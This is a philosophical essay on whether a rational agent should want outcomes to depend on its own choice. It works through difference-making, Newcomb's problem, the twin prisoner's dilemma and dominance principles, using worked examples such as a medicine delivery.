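# Should a rational agent want its choice to make the difference? Decision theory and cooperation between similar agents

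## What it means for a choice to make a difference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend partly on things outside the agent's control. It is mostly about which act to pick, but a less familiar question is which kinds of situation an agent should hope to be in. Suppose a swimmer is drowning. On one beach, you are the only person who could help. On another, a lifeguard is already in the water and will reach the swimmer whatever you do. If you mean to help when you are needed, the swimmer lives on either beach. If you are rational and want the swimmer to live, should you prefer the beach where the rescue depends on you? The answer depends partly on what it means for a choice to make a difference to an outcome, and the ordinary phrase "making a difference" has several meanings.

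People run into the question when they vote, give money or decide whether to do their share. *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox* (Mladenović and Vasić 2024) sets out the standard economic model of voting, in which a self-interested citizen votes only if pB > C, where p is the chance that the vote decides the election, B is the benefit to the citizen if the preferred party wins, and C is the cost of voting. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord 2014) puts p for a US presidential election at no more than about 1 in 12,500 and probably lower, so voting looks like a waste unless the stakes are huge. According to *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues 2022), many donors split their gifts between charities, or fund poverty relief over work on existential risks, even where the alternative would do more good on average. Donors often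 explain this as caution, but the paper argues that this makes sense only if they want to be sure of their own contribution. *Reasons for action* (Gunnemyr and Touborg 2022) notes that in problems such as climate change, no individual makes a perceptible difference, although what millions of people do together may be catastrophic.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts (what the agent can do), states (the relevant facts outside her control), and outcomes (what she gets from a given act in a given state). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers each outcome.

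| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

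The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If being wet is worth 2, being encumbered 4, and being dry and unencumbered 8, the walker ranks the outcomes as before. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

A decision situation is a table of this kind, which lists the acts open to an agent and what would follow from each act in every possible state.

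### Difference-makers and causes

An act is a difference-maker for a good outcome if the outcome occurs when the agent performs the act but not otherwise. The same act can be a difference-maker in one state and not in another. For example, taking an umbrella makes the difference between staying dry and getting wet if it rains, but not if the sun shines.

An action can help cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. If two people push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, each push helps move the car, but neither makes a difference, because the car would have moved without it. Mladenović and Vasić discuss a larger example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which ten friends push a car out of a snowbank when three would have been enough. Goldman holds that every push has some causal influence and that every friend deserves some of the thanks.

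This is awkward for anyone who hopes to define causes as difference-makers. David Lewis, whose theory of causation started from that idea, wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference", but he also saw that a cause sometimes makes no difference to whether its effect happens. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other, who was ready to shoot, holds fire when he sees his partner pull the trigger. The first assassin's taking aim caused the death, although the dictator would have died that day anyway. Lewis's solution was to require only a chain of dependence from cause to effect, even if the effect does not depend directly on the cause. The bullet would not have been in the air if the first assassin had not taken aim, and once it was in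 the air, the death depended on it because the second assassin was no longer about to fire.

McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have conflated two concepts of cause. When a firing squad of eight shoots a prisoner and any one bullet would have killed him, every shooter makes a contribution, but no single shooter makes the difference between his dying and not dying. The squad as a whole does. McDonnell adds that the verdict depends on which difference one has in mind. The prisoner is mortal, so nothing could make the difference between his dying at some time and his never dying. Similarly, in the snowbank case, a fourth friend may make no difference to whether the car comes free but some difference to how soon.

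Contribution also comes in degrees. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) reviews a definition of causation under which every voter in an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, though none is a difference-maker. Halpern measures a voter's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before the result depends on that voter's vote. At 11–0, five others would have to switch sides, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 6–5, no one else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters is a difference-maker and has responsibility 1, the maximum.

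A voter's chance of making a difference depends heavily on which concept of making a difference is used. Suppose a candidate wins an election with 6,000 of 9,999 votes, when 4,000 would have been enough to beat the loser's 3,999. Nobody's vote was decisive. But on the political theorist Richard Tuck's account, which Brennan and Sayre-McCord examine, some particular 4,000 votes settled the result, and each of the winner's supporters has a two-in-three chance of having cast one of them. So a citizen who wants to be among the causes of a good result has a fair chance of success even in a landslide, while one who wants to be decisive has almost none.

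The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) tests whether contributing to an outcome has value when the contribution isn't needed. A demon will destroy the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, and will torture one puppy for each vote against. You can see that 50 people have already voted to save the world. Surely you should not add a fifty-first vote, which would do no good and would hurt a puppy. Yet that vote would contribute to saving the world, and if the value of contributing were proportional to the value of the outcome, even a tiny proportion should outweigh one puppy. The post concludes that unneeded contributions are worth next to nothing. This argument relies heavily on the proportionality assumption. Someone could hold that contributing has a small fixed value whatever the stakes, though that value would have to be very small to fit the post's milder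 version, in which you lose only a lollipop by casting the extra vote. Goldman could also reply that he was talking about moral credit, which people may earn for acts they had no strong reason to perform.

Wanting to be the cause of a good outcome can lead someone to do harm. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah can, although there is room for only one rescuer and Abdullah would do it better. Jacinta gets to be the rescuer, but the child is worse off. Greaves and colleagues therefore turn to the "outcome-comparison" difference, which is how much better things go if you perform an act than if you do nothing. By that measure, Jacinta does better to stand aside.

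### Comparing whole situations

Outcome-comparison also has an odd result when one compares tables instead of rows. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six people and fourteen still die. If it is mild, his help saves two and one still dies. Jon hopes that it is severe, because he would then save more people.

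Jon should clearly help in either situation. He hopes the landslide is severe, but he has no control over that. If he did, the extra deaths would count as part of his own impact, and he would no longer favour the severe landslide. The same paper has a version about Jon's own health. A severe illness threatens to take twenty years off his life, and treatment would restore six of them. A mild illness threatens to take three, and treatment would restore two. It would be crazy for Jon to hope for the severe illness so that treatment could save more years.

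Jon's hope is easy to criticise because the severe landslide kills thirteen more people. The two beaches make a cleaner comparison because the swimmer lives on both. A situation is decisive if the good outcome occurs only if you act, guaranteed if it occurs whatever you do, and hopeless if it fails to occur whatever you do. The question is whether a rational agent should prefer a decisive situation to a guaranteed one, and how she should rank situations when she does not know which kind she is in, as is normal for a voter on the way to the polls.

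Such a preference often won't affect what an agent does. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether that makes the preference harmless. But an agent's hopes can still conflict with what she cares about, and she can occasionally choose her situation, as when a newly qualified doctor picks between a well-staffed hospital and a short-staffed one.

### Newcomb's problem

The definition of a difference-maker depends on what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. This is hard to assess when a choice is evidence for something it does not cause. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

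The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that you would take only that box, and nothing if it guessed that you would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

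Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would have the best expected effects:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose performance is the best news about how things will turn out:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

In both formulas, A is the act, u(A, K) is the utility of doing A in state K, and the sum runs over all the states. A state here is a complete description of the relevant facts that your act cannot influence. The formulas differ only in the probability they use. The causal formula uses the unconditional probability of each state, and the evidential formula uses its probability given that you perform the act. When the act is no evidence about the state, as with the umbrella and the weather, the two rules agree.

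The evidential and causal rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. On the evidential rule, one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and two boxes are worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so you should take one box. On the causal rule, let x be your probability that the million is there. One box is worth 1,000,000x and two boxes are worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, so you should take both, whatever x is. The evidential rule can favour one box even when the predictor is much less reliable. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* raises the sure prize from $1,000 to $10,000 and sets the predictor's reliability at 51%, and one box is still worth more on the evidential rule, by 510,000 to 500,000.

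Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They say it may be wise to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but once the money is in place, taking the second box gets you an extra $1,000. They see the evidential rule as a policy of "managing the news", which means picking acts that indicate good things without causing them. Some evidentialists reply that you already know which way you are leaning, so the act gives you no new evidence and their rule also favours taking both boxes. Gallow doubts that this reply always works, since people may not know their own beliefs and desires that clearly.

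### The prisoner's dilemma

A similar conflict arises between two people. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The general form, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, has two players who each either cooperate or defect. In the one-shot game they play once. The usual payoffs, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, are these, with yours first:

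| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for you either way, and the same holds for the other player, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3.

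Now suppose the other player is your psychological twin, who thinks as you do, and you both know it. Lewis observed that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice taking the place of the prediction. If you are certain that your twin will match you, the evidential rule gives cooperation a value of 3 and defection 1. The causal rule still favours defection, because you have no contact with your twin and your choice cannot affect your twin's.

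Whether your cooperation makes the difference to mutual cooperation depends on how you read "what would have happened". On the reading Lewis used for causation, you hold the past fixed up to the moment of choice and change only the act, so your twin's choice stays the same. Your cooperation then makes the difference if your twin is going to cooperate, but nothing you do will bring about mutual cooperation if your twin is going to defect. If you are sure that the two choices match, however, you can also reason that you will both cooperate if you cooperate and both defect if you defect, so mutual cooperation seems to depend entirely on you. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" and functional decision theory, a more recent rival to CDT and EDT, both allow reasoning of roughly this kind in rational choice.

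## The argument for wanting the outcome to depend on you

Predictors and twins complicate matters, so it helps to begin with an agent whose choice is no evidence about anyone else's. There is a simple argument that such an agent should want the good outcome to depend on her:

1. You prefer that the good outcome occurs.
2. If it depended on you, you would choose the act that secures it.
3. You should rank situations by what you expect to happen in them.
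4. So you should prefer a situation in which your act settles the matter.

This argument is a reconstruction. No published work appears to set it out in these steps, although people often talk as if they accepted it. The nearest published discussion is in Greaves and colleagues, who describe Jon, a rescuer who hopes for a severe landslide. They compare him with the economist Brian Duncan's "impact philanthropist", a donor who wants to make a difference and so gets no enjoyment from children who save themselves. Jon and the donor both start out wanting to make a difference, whereas the argument above assumes only that you want the good outcome. If the argument worked, even someone with no interest in her own role would have a reason to want to be needed.

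The premises are plausible. The first is true of anyone who cares about the outcome, and the second is true of anyone willing to make the sacrifice the act requires. The third is the ordinary thought that the better things go in a situation, the more it is worth hoping for. The argument's weak point is its conclusion, which doesn't specify what a decisive situation is supposed to be better than.

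### A delivery in three situations

Suppose a patient in a remote village needs a medicine by tonight. Her getting it is worth 100, and driving it to her would use time and petrol worth 5. In the decisive situation, only you can bring it. In the guaranteed situation, a nurse is already bringing another dose and will certainly arrive. In the hopeless situation, a flood has cut the village off, and you would have to turn back at the river.

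| | Decisive | Guaranteed | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| You drive | 95 | 95 | −5 |
| You stay at home | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The better of the two | 95 | 100 | 0 |

If you know which situation you are in, you will drive in the decisive one and stay at home in the other two. The decisive situation is then worth 95, the guaranteed one 100 and the hopeless one 0. The decisive situation is far better than the hopeless one, as the argument implies, but the same premises imply that it is worse than the guaranteed one by 5. Someone who wants the patient to get the medicine, and who ranks situations by what she expects to happen, should hope that the nurse is on the way.

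Even if the drive were free, the decisive and guaranteed situations would both be worth 100, and you would have no reason to prefer either. So the argument proves that the decisive situation is better than the hopeless one, but not that it is better than the guaranteed one.

The stronger conclusion requires the further premise that the good outcome is less likely when it doesn't depend on you. People can easily assume this without noticing, because they usually contrast "it depends on me" with "there is nothing I can do". A voter in a district that the other party always wins may well wish that her vote could change the result, but she has no such reason to want a close race if her own party always wins there.

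The way people plan may also make the argument look better than it is. When you are deciding whether to drive, it makes sense to concentrate on the decisive column because it is the only one that favours driving. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the other possibilities are bad. The guaranteed column gives you no reason to drive because the patient is already safe.

One could try to repair the argument by changing what counts as the good outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that a description of an outcome can include who brought it about, so "you saved the patient" and "the nurse saved the patient" could be different outcomes with different utilities. If saving her yourself is worth an extra b to you, the decisive situation is worth 95 + b, and you should prefer it to the guaranteed one if b is more than 5.

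Expected utility theory permits this, but the repaired argument no longer starts from only a desire that the patient be treated. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a theorist who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any apparently irrational preference look rational. One response is to limit which distinctions an agent may reasonably care about. A defender of the argument would then need to give an independent reason to think that b is greater than zero.

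### When chance would settle the outcome

The guaranteed and hopeless situations are extremes. Often the alternative to relying on you is an uncertain process that you don't control. Suppose the nurse is coming in an old van, which gets through with probability q at no cost to you. Let r be the probability that you would make the drive if the delivery depended on you. The two situations have these expected values:

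Decisive: r × (100 − 5) = 95r

Left to chance: 100q

It is better for the outcome to depend on you only if 95r is greater than 100q. If r is 0.9, the decisive situation is worth 85.5, so it is better only if q is below 0.855. You should therefore hope that the delivery depends on you if the van gets through 80% of the time, and on the van if it gets through 90% of the time.

Setting q to 0 gives the hopeless situation and setting it to 1 gives the guaranteed one. Because r can't be more than 1, the threshold can't be more than 0.95, and the decisive situation never beats the guaranteed one. For an outcome worth V and an act that costs c, the condition is:

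q < r × (1 − c/V)

When the stakes are very large compared with the cost, as in a rescue from drowning, c/V is close to zero and the threshold is close to r. The comparison then depends mainly on whether you are more reliable than whatever would otherwise determine the outcome. A newly qualified doctor who would treat a patient correctly 90% of the time should hope the case goes to a colleague who would do so 95% of the time.

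Decision analysts measure the "value of control", which *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) defines as the most that a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. If the van has a 70% chance of getting through, a wizard who could guarantee that it does would be worth 100 − 70 = 30. Taking over the delivery yourself is worth less, because you have to pay for the drive and might not make it. With r at 0.9, the gain from taking over is 85.5 − 70 = 15.5. If the van's chance is 90%, the gain is −4.5, and you should pay to avoid having to make the delivery yourself.

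According to *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, an agent never loses by gaining control of a variable that chance would otherwise settle. This is because the best of several options can't be worse than their average. This standard result assumes that the agent chooses optimally, that control is free and that taking control loses no information. It doesn't conflict with the delivery example, because there the drive costs 5 and you might fail to make it. If r were 1 and the drive were free, the decisive situation would be at least as good as any chance process, and it would tie with the guaranteed one.

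The textbook also shows that taking control can do harm by destroying information. An agent has to decide whether to call for help when there may be a fire, and it can check for smoke first. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent could control the smoke and also see whether there was a fire, the figure would rise to −2.0. If it controlled the smoke without seeing the fire, the figure would fall to −23.2, because smoke would no longer be a sign of fire. Similarly, if the clinic sent its van only on days when a blood test showed that the patient needed a dose of the medicine, someone who took over the deliveries without seeing the tests could do worse than the clinic.

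Control can have side effects too. Shachter and Heckerman mention a software upgrade that fixes old bugs but introduces new ones, and a wish on a monkey's paw that brings wealth but makes the family less safe. So you can be worse off when the outcome depends on you than when it depends on chance, even if you are certain to act, because the way you bring it about can change other things.

### What you would do and what you could do

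The second premise is about what you *would* do if the outcome depended on you, rather than what you *could* do. Ethicists have long disputed this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) presents it through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could write the review, but if she agreed to do it, she would freely choose not to write it.

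Actualists say she should decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she agreed. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

If the professor agrees, the student's prospects depend on her rather than on a less able reviewer who will at least do the job. If we rank these options by what we expect to happen, the student is better off not depending on Professor Procrastinate. A possibilist can accept this ranking, since possibilism is about what the professor is obliged to do, not how likely she is to do it. The third premise of the argument therefore requires a realistic estimate of r, however capable the agent is.

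Such an estimate can also lie between the two extremes. *Probabilism* proposes a middle way between actualism and possibilism. In one of its examples, a doctor, Stella, can give her patient Bob two injections. Both together would cure him, the first alone would harm him, and with neither he would stay ill. Suppose the cure would improve his condition by as much as the harm would worsen it. Then giving the first injection has the better expected result only if the chance that Stella will give the second is more than one half. The threshold for the medicine delivery comes from a similar calculation.

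Some philosophers would object to putting a probability on your own choice. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. According to the paper, something is wrong with this attitude, because he is speculating about his conduct when it is his to decide. Someone who says "I would only make the drive nine times in ten, so I hope it isn't up to me" could be making the same mistake.

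*Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains the difference between predicting and deciding by comparing two ways of expecting to lose a game. You might predict that you will lose, based on evidence that your opponent is better, or decide to lose, based on what you see as reasons to lose. So your record of missed deliveries may be good evidence about what you will do without being a reason to miss the next one.

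The objection is strongest when you are about to choose and nothing prevents you from making the drive. It has less force when you are thinking about a choice you will face next month, or when the doubt is about something other than your will, such as your knowledge, your skill or the car. If the doubt is about the car, you would pay for the drive even when the car breaks down on the way. The decisive situation is then worth 90 − 5 = 85, and the threshold for q is 0.85.

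If the objection succeeds, you should treat r as 1, because the choice is yours and you are resolved to make the drive. The threshold then rises from 0.855 to 0.95, so you should prefer to be decisive in somewhat more cases. You should still prefer the guaranteed situation to the decisive one, because the drive leaves you 5 worse off.

### Learning afterwards that it depended on you

The argument looks stronger if we ask the question after the act. Suppose you have driven to the edge of the village and handed the medicine to a guide, and you don't yet know whether the patient got a dose. You think the probability is 0.2 that the situation was decisive, 0.5 that it was guaranteed and 0.3 that it was hopeless. Someone then tells you that it was decisive. Is this good news?

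The answer requires assuming that your drive is neither evidence about the situation nor an influence on it, so that each of the three situations has the same probability whether or not you drove. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts, probabilistically for evidential decision theory and causally for causal decision theory. The assumption would be false if, for example, the nurse reasoned as you do, since your decision to drive would then be evidence about hers.

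If you drove, the patient gets the medicine in the decisive and guaranteed situations, so the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If you stayed at home, she gets it only in the guaranteed situation, so the chance is 0.5. When you learn which situation it was, you should update by the standard rule, conditionalisation, which makes your new probability for anything equal to your old probability for it given what you have learned.

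| What you learn | Chance of success if you drove | Chance of success if you stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| It was decisive | 1 | 0 |
| It was guaranteed | 1 | 1 |
| It was hopeless | 0 | 0 |

Learning that the situation was decisive is very good news for someone who made the drive, because the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 1, but terrible news for someone who stayed at home, because the chance falls from 0.5 to 0. This version of the argument therefore supports the conclusion that if you have made the drive and want the patient to get her medicine, you should hope to learn that the situation was decisive rather than remain in doubt.

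But "it was guaranteed" is equally good news for you, because it also raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 1. Both pieces of news rule out the hopeless situation, which was the only one in which your drive could fail. Once you learn that the situation wasn't hopeless, you can be certain that the patient got the medicine, and finding out whether it was decisive or guaranteed doesn't change that. By contrast, someone who stayed at home should put the chance of success at 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, after learning that the situation wasn't hopeless. Her estimate will then go to 0 if she learns it was decisive, or to 1 if she learns it was guaranteed.

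The tie remains when the cost of the drive is included. Gallow defines the desirability of a piece of news as how well satisfied you would expect your desires to be if you learned only that the news was true, which is also how the evidential rule scores an act. "You drove" has a desirability of 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. "You drove and it was decisive" and "you drove and it was guaranteed" each have a desirability of 100 − 5 = 95, because you have spent the 5 in either case.

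Many people would still feel differently about the two. A driver may think she wasted an evening if she learns that the nurse was there all along, and feel proud if she learns that nobody else was coming. Gallow's distinction between news about what the world has already provided and news about how much your act improves on it helps to explain this. Driving is better than staying at home by 95 in the decisive situation and worse by 5 in the guaranteed one. So learning that you were in the decisive situation is good news about your contribution, while learning that you were in the guaranteed one is good news about what the world provided.

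Gallow argues that when you choose an act, you should consider news about how much it would improve things and ignore news about what the world has provided. That is sound advice for deciding whether to drive. Driving improves things by 0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 5 = 15 on average, so you should go. But it doesn't follow that you should care less about what the world has provided when you are hoping for one situation over another, since a dose from the nurse does the patient as much good as a dose from you.

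The timing of the news also matters. If you learn which situation you are in before you set off, you can stay at home unless you are needed. The guaranteed situation is then worth 100 and the decisive one is still worth 95, so "it is guaranteed" becomes the better news. Your expected value before hearing the news also rises, from 65 to 0.2 × 95 + 0.5 × 100 = 69, because you avoid the 80% chance of a pointless drive. This is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which says that an agent who maximises expected utility will always want free evidence that may bear on her decision.

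Shachter and Heckerman measure good news of this kind by its "value of revelation", a concept they credit to the decision analyst Ronald Howard. It is how much better off an agent should be on observing that an uncertain variable took its best value. They note that it is hard to think of this as an amount someone would pay, because the agent only observes the variable and does nothing to change it. Hoping that you were decisive is likewise a hope for good news about something you don't change. Once you have made the drive, you can be glad to hear that the patient had no other source of medicine, but this gives you no reason to have stopped the nurse from coming.

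Two situations can also offer the same overall chance of success while differing in how much depends on you. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, by Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Fin Moorhouse (Forethought, January 2026), discusses this for humanity's future. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of flourishing. This could be because the outcome is open and depends on what people do today, or because there is a 90% chance that we are effectively doomed and flourishing is more or less certain otherwise. On Attubato and Moorhouse's numbers, allowing for uncertainty about which is true makes work aimed at flourishing look about half as promising. That is a reason to consider working on something else, but not to hope that the future is open, since the chance of flourishing is 10% in both cases.

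We can change the medicine delivery in the same way. The original probabilities were 0.2 decisive, 0.5 guaranteed and 0.3 hopeless. In the new case they are 0.7 decisive, 0.3 hopeless and zero guaranteed. If you are certain to drive, the patient has a 70% chance of getting the medicine in either case, and both are worth 65. Your drive adds 70 percentage points to her chances in the second case and only 20 in the first, but people who rank situations by what they expect to happen in them should be indifferent. If you have only a 90% chance of driving, the first case is worth 50 + 0.9 × 15 = 63.5 and the second is worth 0.9 × 65 = 58.5, so even a small doubt about whether you will drive is a reason to hope that less depends on you.

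## The principles used to rank situations

The medicine delivery example used specific utilities, but its ranking of the three situations (guaranteed first, then decisive, then hopeless) doesn't depend on the exact numbers. More general principles about what makes one thing at least as good as another give the same order. Someone who wants to rank decisive situations first would have to show that one of these principles supports that ranking, or reject one of them.

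### Transitivity

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". A ranking is transitive if, for any three things it ranks:

A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C

Transitivity lets you combine comparisons. If the guaranteed situation is at least as good as the decisive one, and the decisive one is at least as good as the hopeless one, then the guaranteed situation is at least as good as the hopeless one. But you can't use transitivity to rank two situations just because both are better than a third. Suppose you would rather make the delivery yourself than leave it to a van that gets through half the time, and would also rather leave it to the nurse than to the van. Those preferences don't determine whether you should prefer to make the delivery yourself or leave it to the nurse. People make this mistake when they go from "better that it depends on me than that it's out of my hands" to "better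 me than the nurse", because "out of my hands" covers both good and bad cases.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and you own A. You would swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, paying a little each time, and end up with what you started with and less money. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses arguments of this kind to defend both transitivity and completeness, the requirement that an agent have a view about every pair of options. Completeness is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgements you actually hold. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that you could fill the gaps in your preferences without breaking the other rules of rationality, especially transitivity.

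The economist Charles Manski is more sceptical about transitivity. He thinks decision theory should help an agent with the choice she actually faces, and from that perspective he finds a clear foundation for transitivity only when dominance orders the actions. This doubt is serious for hopes, because an agent usually faces only one of the situations she ranks. But it doesn't affect the ranking of the three delivery situations, because dominance orders those.

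A desire to make a difference can itself produce a cycle. Greaves and colleagues measure the difference an act makes against doing nothing. They mention that one could instead measure each act against whatever the alternative is, and that an agent who dislikes risk in her own contribution would then have cyclical preferences. They don't give an example, but it is easy to build one. Suppose three rescue plans would save these numbers of people in three equally likely states:

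| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plan B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Plan C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each plan saves two people on average. A very cautious agent might compare plans in pairs and pick the one whose worst possible shortfall against the other is smaller. Plan A falls short of B by at most one life, while B could fall short of A by two, so she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C, and C to A. An agent who asks only how good each plan is can't have these circular preferences, because each plan has the same value whatever she compares it with.

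### Dominance between situations

Greaves and colleagues define statewise dominance for acts. Writing A(s) for the outcome of act A in state s, B statewise dominates A if:

B(s) is at least as good as A(s) in every state s, and better in at least one state that has positive probability

They hold that preferences that track what is better must at least respect this principle. The definition compares acts within one situation, but we can extend it to compare whole situations by treating your own act as the unknown. If you drive, the guaranteed situation is worth 95, the decisive one 95 and the hopeless one −5. If you stay at home, they are worth 100, 0 and 0. So the guaranteed situation is as good as the decisive one if you drive, and better if you stay at home. The decisive situation is better than the hopeless one if you drive, and as good if you stay at home.

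This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely you are to drive. But it compares situations with your act held fixed, and people may act differently in different situations. Suppose there is a backup: if you stay at home, a van will set out, with a 50% chance of getting through. Driving is then worth 95 and staying at home 50, compared with 95 and 0 in the decisive situation, so the situation with the backup dominates. But suppose you would always drive if there were no backup, and only one time in ten if you knew about the van. The situation with the backup is then worth 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5, and the decisive one is worth 95. The decisive situation can therefore be better for someone who is less likely to act when others might step in.

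That problem can't reverse the original ranking, however erratically you behave. The worst result in the guaranteed situation is 95, which is also the best result in the decisive one. The worst result in the decisive situation is 0, which is also the best in the hopeless one.

Dominance can't rank two situations when each is better in some state. If the alternative to relying on you is a van that gets through 80% of the time, you do better with the van when it gets through and worse when it doesn't, so you need probabilities to rank them. Greaves and colleagues accept that statewise dominance is often too weak to decide between plausible preferences, and add a stronger principle, stochastic dominance, which matters most for attitudes to risk.

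Their landslide case shows what it is like to violate dominance between situations. Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save six people instead of two. These are the deaths in each case:

| | Severe landslide | Mild landslide |
|---|---|---|
| Jon helps | 14 | 1 |
| Jon does not help | 20 | 3 |

The mild landslide is better whatever Jon does, so his hope violates dominance.

Jon is still right to prefer helping to not helping in either landslide, because ranking acts within one situation by the difference they make gives the same order as ranking them by how good their outcomes are. The difference an act makes is the goodness of its outcome minus the goodness of what would happen if he did nothing, and he subtracts the same amount from every act in that situation. The amount changes from one situation to another. He measures his help in the severe landslide against twenty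 deaths and in the mild one against three, which leaves out the seventeen extra deaths that the severe landslide threatens.

Greaves and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that a desire to make a difference conflicts with benevolence. Someone could have this desire when comparing acts within each situation but not when comparing situations. They also suggest that a fully benevolent person might prefer the *act* of helping in a severe disaster, because it is morally more notable, while still thinking the outcome worse. A firefighter can be prouder of fighting a large fire than a small one without wishing for large fires.

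Both suggestions may defend Jon, but neither defends the argument for wanting the outcome to depend on you, because that argument's conclusion is a preference between situations based on how well things go rather than on which acts are admirable.

### Larger sets of options

Another way to defend decisive situations is to think of them as offering more options. Economists have studied a rule about this. If every option in set B is also in set A, then:

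A ≽ B

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and will later choose one item from it. The rule follows at once if the value of a set is the value of its best member:

U(A) = max u(x), taken over every option x in A

Adding options can raise the maximum or leave it where it was, but can't lower it.

This rule is the most favorable to the argument so far. Suppose the drive is free, and describe outcomes only by whether the patient gets the medicine. In the guaranteed situation, the only possible outcome is that she gets it. In the decisive situation, you choose whether she gets it. The outcomes available in the decisive situation include the guaranteed one, so the decisive situation is at least as good. But it isn't better, because the only extra option is to leave her without medicine, which you would never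 choose. The two situations therefore tie, as they did in the earlier calculation for a free drive.

In Kreps's theory, a larger set of options can be strictly better than a smaller one even when its best option looks no better today, because you may not yet know which option you will want. The union of two sets can therefore be better than either set alone. Suppose you will need a car to cross a river if the water is low and a boat if it is high, and the two are equally likely. Having only a car or only a boat gives you a 50% chance of crossing, but having both guarantees that you can cross.

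Decisive situations have a real advantage in that they let you stop something that may turn out to be bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the patient will turn out to be allergic to the medicine, in which case a dose would do harm worth −100. You would find out before setting off, but nobody could warn the nurse. If the delivery depends on you, its expected value is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5. If the nurse is coming regardless, it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so you should hope that the delivery depends on you. This advantage disappears when the outcome is certain to be good.

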